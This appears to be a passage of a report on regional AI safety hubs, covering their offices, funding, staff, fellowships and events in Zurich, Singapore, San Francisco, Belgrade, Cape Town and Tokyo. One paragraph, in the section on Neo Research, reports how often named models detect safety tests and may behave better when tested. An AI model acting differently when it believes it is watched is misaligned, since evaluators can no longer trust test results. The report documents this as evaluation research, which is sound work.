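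Participants rated the day 4.6 out of 5 on average, and 80% left with concrete next steps for a career in AI safety, according to Swiss AI Safety Days' *Save the date* (2026). The organisers published these results while promoting the next event and didn't report how many people had answered. A "next step" could be anything from a job application to a reading list. It would be more informative to know how many participants had since found work in the field, and the new director's duties include following up on the people they advise.

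The successor, Swiss AI Safety Days, had a national name and was twice as long. The organisers planned it for 7–8 November 2026 at ETH Zurich, with more than 300 participants and 30 organisations. They wanted more organisers and a longer planning period than in 2025. It is unclear how many people came.

### PEAKS and EA Switzerland

Zurich AI Safety promised its director a desk at PEAKS, a shared office in the city centre. EA Switzerland and Apollo Research were working there in early 2026. PEAKS's *Tuesday Writing Circle* describes the office as a coworking space for effective altruism and AI safety, while the hosts of its public *Apocaloptimist Movie Night* called it "our AI safety co-working space". The broader description seems more accurate, because people also use the office for work unrelated to AI.

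EA Switzerland (EACH) appears to run the PEAKS office in Zurich. In an advertisement for a career adviser, EACH referred to "our PEAKS office" and offered coworking days there to people in its mentoring programme. The local chapter, EA Zurich, has used the same address for *Public Co-Working in the Zurich Office*, which was open to visitors every Thursday. They had to register first because desks were limited.

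Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Switzerland* (2023) records a grant of CHF 90,756, about $101,000, in June 2023 for a coworking space in Zurich. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant to provide a workspace for researchers and other professionals working on AI safety and other global catastrophic risks. The space is very likely the PEAKS office, given EA Switzerland's role, though the grant record doesn't use that name. It is uncertain who has paid the rent since that grant.

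EA Switzerland helped seek funding for the salary of Zurich AI Safety's director, was to host the director in its office, and gives the group's members career advice. AI Safety Berlin has no comparable supporter, even though its main organiser once ran EA Germany. The Swiss arrangement spares a small group from building its own administration, but it also ties the group to EA Switzerland's finances. The director's duties in the 2026 job description included building what Zurich AI Safety would need to operate independently.

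### Policy partners and the Geneva summit

Zurich AI Safety wanted to connect technically trained people from its events to policy work by introducing them to two other Swiss organisations, the Simon Institute, which works on international governance, and the think tank Pour Demain. The three organisations were separate, with no sign of shared staff or money. The introductions could lead to jobs, because in August 2026 Pour Demain Europe (2026) planned to grow from five staff to at least ten.

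All of them have an unusual opportunity in the Geneva AI Summit, scheduled for 21–22 June 2027 according to C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026). In 2025 Zurich AI Safety wanted to use its network to steer the summit towards safety. The 2026 advertisement asked the director only to explore how the group could contribute to Switzerland's role before the summit, which is more realistic for a city group with one employee. C4DT, a digital trust centre at the Lausanne university EPFL, got its own conference approved for the summit's official programme of preliminary events, so a Zurich event might qualify too.

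If the director started in May 2026 as planned, the contract ends in June 2027, the month of the summit. The director will need to find the next grant before then.

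## Singapore, San Francisco, Belgrade, Cape Town and Tokyo

Zurich AI Safety spent about four years as a volunteer group before it could pay a director. The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) grew from 1.2 full-time posts to 10 in less than a year, according to its *Head of Operations* job advertisement, which closed on 8 October 2026. Over that period it changed from a city group into an international research organisation.

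SASH, a coworking, events and community space founded by Miro Plueckebaum (also spelled Pluckebaum), launched in early 2025. In April 2025 Plueckebaum was managing SASH's partnerships part-time, according to SCAI's *Miro PLUECKEBAUM* (2025), a contributor's profile from a Singapore government conference on AI. Plueckebaum spent the rest of the time working at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Plueckebaum had previously led product work in Singapore and Beijing for ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Miro Pluckebaum* also lists a post at GovAI and a degree from Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University in Beijing. These ties to China and Britain help explain the direction SASH took later.

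The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) had 112 people at its launch party. Five early members, from Truthful AI, FAR.AI, Apart Research, The Future Society and PlethorAI, were due to give short talks about their work, on subjects ranging from the inner workings of models to governance. SASH was then much like a small version of LISA.

The party took place at 22 Cross Street, a WeWork building that also housed Lorong AI, a coworking hub for people who build or use AI of any kind. The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) ran events for beginners there as well. Its *Intro to AI Safety* had 67 sign-ups and included a recorded talk by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, short talks by a researcher and a governance analyst, and group discussions. SASH also co-hosted BlueDot Impact's first community event in the city, *AI Safety Meet-Up Singapore*, which drew 91 people. The only employee named on public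 pages from this period is Valerie Pang, who is listed as programme manager in Lorong AI's undated *Chop Chop Talk Shop*.

### The search for a director

By September 2025, the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) wanted someone to run it full time. Its advertisement, *Executive Director*, offered S$120,000 to S$150,000 a year (roughly US$93,000 to US$117,000) for a post based in Singapore. The director would raise money, build relations with governments and start a residency for AI safety experts. SASH listed overseeing the coworking space under "additional responsibilities", along with expenses and paperwork, so coworking was already becoming a smaller part of the plan. In a second copy of the advertisement, SASH preferred candidates who had raised more than $500,000 for a mission-driven organisation.

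It is unclear whether SASH hired anyone. A year later, its listed leaders included Plueckebaum as managing director but no executive director. The founder may have taken on the advertised work, or SASH may have dropped the post when its plans changed in December.

SASH also registered its own company, Singapore AI Safety Hub Ltd, on 29 December 2025, according to Scam.SG, a business-checking site that copies data from Singapore's company register. It is a public company limited by guarantee, a legal form that has no shareholders and suits nonprofits. SASH had already been active for most of a year, and it is unclear which legal entity held its money and signed its contracts before then.

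### From local hub to international research

SASH's current mission is to help people from different countries, especially China and the West, work together on technical AI safety. It runs programmes, such as fellowships and events, and does applied research. In autumn 2026 Plueckebaum ran SASH, mainly from London. Vivian Leung, the director of programmes, was based in Singapore and had spent 12 years in the United Nations and other multilateral bodies. A third member of staff, Zac Richardson, was special projects manager in September 2026 (The Business Times, *Zac Richardson*). He and Plueckebaum had just published an opinion piece in that newspaper on how Singapore could help to pace AI development.

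SASH planned to double its staff again, to 20, within a few months. It was also setting up a British entity, Seabridge AI, but hadn't finished incorporating it or registering it as a charity. It was considering a London office in a coworking space that specialises in AI safety and already houses similar organisations. SASH didn't name the space, but the description fits LISA. SASH also planned to rebrand as "a more global organisation" but hadn't announced the new name. Seabridge AI is an obvious candidate, though SASH used that name only for the British entity.

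The growth must have been expensive. SASH expected to pay its head of operations US$125,000 to US$175,000 or more, which was higher than the executive director's pay a year earlier. SASH didn't say in the advertisement who was funding it.

### The 2026 fellowship

SASH's first residential fellowship was scheduled for 21 September to 4 December 2026. Fellows moved to Singapore to do research on technical safety or governance, and each met a mentor every week. They received S$5,000 a month, free housing and travel, and up to US$30,000 in computing power if their project needed it. SASH wanted people with a record of strong technical research, so the fellowship didn't suit newcomers from its meetups.

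The mentors came from both sides of the divide that SASH wants to bridge, and included researchers from Oxford, the National University of Singapore, and the Chinese universities Tsinghua and Fudan. Ryan Kidd of MATS advised the programme, according to HeySuccess' *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*. Kidd also co-founded LISA.

SASH says that its programmes attract up to 6,000 applicants per cohort and that former participants now work in government, leading AI companies and other safety organisations. Those participants must have come from earlier programmes, because the fellowship had barely begun when SASH published the claim. The number of applicants measures interest in the programmes more than their results.

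### Neo Research and SASH's other claims

SASH says it has built the world's first portable, physical proof of concept for inference verification, which means checking that a computer running an AI model is doing the work its owner has declared. Such checks could help countries that don't trust each other keep an agreement on AI. SASH also says it has published research with the governments of Korea and Singapore on cyber risk and the governance of AI agents, and has launched Asia's first independent evaluator of frontier AI safety. By its own count, it achieved 80% of this in the eight months before the advertisement.

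The evaluator is almost certainly Neo Research. Clement Neo, one of the five speakers at SASH's launch party, founded it with Plueckebaum, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Neo Research measured how often models detect that they are taking a safety test, because a model that does may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score, nearly 80%, so the problem is not confined to Chinese models.

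A member from another organisation and SASH's founder started a research group together, Neo Research. This is the best evidence that SASH's shared office led to something new, although the two may have met earlier. AI Safety Speaker events' *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests* introduced Neo Research as an independent organisation, but in autumn 2026 SASH still had to establish it as a separate company. Neo Research may be independent of the AI developers whose models it tests without yet being independent of SASH.

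### SASH and the Singapore government

SASH's links to the government are easier to confirm than its research claims, because the same event pages list both SASH and a government agency. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which develops Singapore's AI governance policies, supported *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, a workshop that SASH ran with Concordia AI and the Safe AI Forum. Concordia AI is a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Workshop participants discussed which research aims from the 2025 government conference were still urgent. IMDA, Concordia AI and SASH were also partners in SGInnovate's *AI Safety Social* on 23 January 2026, a side event to a large AI research conference. SASH was a community partner for Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore*, where an IMDA official spoke on the panel.

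These events show that officials are willing to work with SASH, but not that the government funds it or follows its advice. Singapore is a city-state, so the same group could serve as both the city's meeting place and the country's AI safety organisation. Unlike the groups in Toronto and Berlin, SASH had no separate national body to join or support.

### What became of the meetups and desks

Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) has continued its local events, but now runs the larger ones with partners. Its *AI Safety Social*, held with FAR.AI and Lorong AI on 28 August 2026, had 95 listed attendees. The hosts had to approve each registration, and the evening included talks and time to meet visiting researchers.

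Spectra, a volunteer-run community initiative affiliated with SASH, has taken on some of the smaller gatherings in Singapore. At its *Focus Group*, Spectra asked participants what safe AI meant to them and what they wanted the new initiative to do. Fifteen people signed up, and those who had taken a course got priority. Spectra's *[Reading Group] AI Safety* was easier to join, because participants read the papers during the session and didn't have to prepare.

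It is unclear whether SASH still offers desks to people from other organisations. In 2026 it still had a hub in Chinatown, where its fellows were to work, and it was planning a permanent office for up to 40 people. That office would have about 20 places left once SASH had 20 employees, and future fellows could fill many of those. At least one of the other organisations, FAR.AI, needs SASH's desks less than it did, because it announced its own office in the city in July 2026, in *FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*.

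### Mox, San Francisco

San Francisco had the opposite problem from Singapore, with plenty of people working on AI but no shared office for those working on AI safety. Austin Chen of Manifund wondered why the main AI safety hubs were all across the bay in Berkeley. Chen asked people at three of those hubs (Constellation, Lighthaven and FAR Labs) and at Open Philanthropy. They all thought a San Francisco hub made sense, but hoped someone else would start it.

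Chen then opened Mox, probably in February 2025. It occupied two floors on Mission Street, with about 20,000 square feet (1,900 square metres) of space. In its first six weeks it gained more than 40 coworking members and hosted 20 events, including hackathons, dinners and retreats. Chen wanted it to bring people from effective altruism and AI safety together with the city's technology companies and AI laboratories. A commenter who supported the project said that people travel between San Francisco and Berkeley less than you might expect, so the Berkeley offices didn't meet the need.

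Manifund put $300,000 toward Mox's deposit, rent and running costs. Six weeks after opening, Mox had enough money left for about two more months. Chen had applied to Open Philanthropy and the EA Infrastructure Fund, and promised to keep Mox open for the rest of its lease, about 12 months, even if both rejected the application. In that case, Mox would look for clients who could pay well, whether or not they shared its mission, and Chen might make a large personal donation.

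Mox's members paid subsidised fees. Chen guessed that donations and investment would cover 20% to 50% of the costs, and that fees, events and other programmes would cover the rest. Donors could treat their gifts as purchases of "impact certificates", which are shares in the credit for whatever Mox achieves. Chen valued all the credit at $8 million before new donations, so a gift of about $80,000 would have bought 1%. In theory, a later funder might buy the certificates, and the donor could give that money to another project. But Chen warned that there was hardly any market for them, and that donors might never get any money back.

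Chen was unusually frank about the case against Mox, acknowledging that coworking spaces seemed to be bad businesses, partly because tenants get most of the benefit. Several similar projects had failed or were failing, including the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley. Chen also thought that shared offices might distract people or encourage groupthink, and that perhaps the most interesting work in San Francisco happened inside the AI laboratories anyway. The point about tenants is a serious objection for an investor, but it matters less to a charity that wants the tenants to benefit. It also helps explain why such spaces keep asking donors for money.

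*Communities* reports that Mox was still open and "very active" on 30 March 2026, about when its original lease was due to end. Mox began as a Manifund project and doesn't appear to serve a national AI safety organisation.

### A cheap office in Belgrade

Volunteers from EA Serbia started an AI safety office in Belgrade on a much smaller budget. An individual donor paid for the first three months, August to October, probably in 2023. The office cost about €550 a month for three rooms with space for 8 to 15 people, or €37 to €69 per person when full. Another 20 people could work in the café downstairs, which had the same owner. The volunteers offered the desks for free, first to people working on AI safety and then, if there was room, to people doing research for effective altruism.

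They had little local demand to rely on. EA Serbia had about 30 people, of whom around six wanted careers in AI safety research or policy. The volunteers hoped instead to attract researchers from abroad, especially from Russia and China, whose citizens could come to Serbia without a visa. When a reader suggested Budapest, Prague or Lisbon, one organiser replied that all three were out of reach for many people with weaker passports. The organisers thought that a mostly Western movement often overlooked this.

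The argument applies well to researchers who bring their own grant or remote job. It applies less well to those who need a local employer, since the right to enter a country doesn't always include the right to work there. The project also had no legal entity that could issue invitations to people who needed visas. The volunteers hoped to add cheap housing later and were looking for a second donor to give about $30,000.

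The AISafety.com directory now lists a "low-cost" coworking space called Belgrade AI Safety, for individuals and organisations. It may well be the same project under a new name, now charging for desks, but the matching city and purpose don't prove that the same people run it or that the office has stayed open throughout. The first office was a project of the national effective altruism group, and it is unclear whether the current space is still connected to that group.

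### AI Safety South Africa and its Cape Town space

AI Safety South Africa is a national organisation that runs events, courses and a coworking space called AI Safety Cape Town. Leo Hyams was its executive director in June 2026. The organisation's founding date and the cost of the Cape Town space are uncertain, but the funding of its largest known programme is well documented.

A three-month research fellowship in Cape Town, which ended in April 2026, focused on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with people and with each other. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that about 1 in 100 applicants got a place. With 10 fellows, that implies roughly 1,000 applications. The foundation paid for part of the programme and oversaw the research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities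 Fund also contributed money, and the company Lambda provided computing power.

AI Safety South Africa led the project, using a method borrowed from the PIBBSS fellowship. The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative was another partner, and more than 80 guests came to the closing showcase at the university. In one project, Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool to explore whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a discussion.

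Hyams thought the fellowship had proved that Cape Town could host world-class programmes. It attracted mentors from Google DeepMind and MIT, and many applicants. It is less clear how much it helped people already in the city. The ten fellows came from eight countries, so at most three were from South Africa. Local people may have gained more from the showcase, and from working alongside the fellows, than from the fellowship places.

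### AI Safety Tokyo and the AI Alignment Network

AI Safety Tokyo holds a *benkyōkai*, or study group, every month to help people keep up with AI safety research. *Communities* calls it Japan's main AI safety community, so it has a national role despite its name. Its organisers, founding date and funding are uncertain.

The AI Alignment Network, or ALIGN, is closer to a national organisation. It tries to strengthen alignment research in Japan and the surrounding region through its members' contacts in universities and companies. The directory lists ALIGN and the Tokyo study group separately, with no mention of a formal link. The study group appears better suited to newcomers, while ALIGN's contacts appear more useful to researchers looking for colleagues or an institution.
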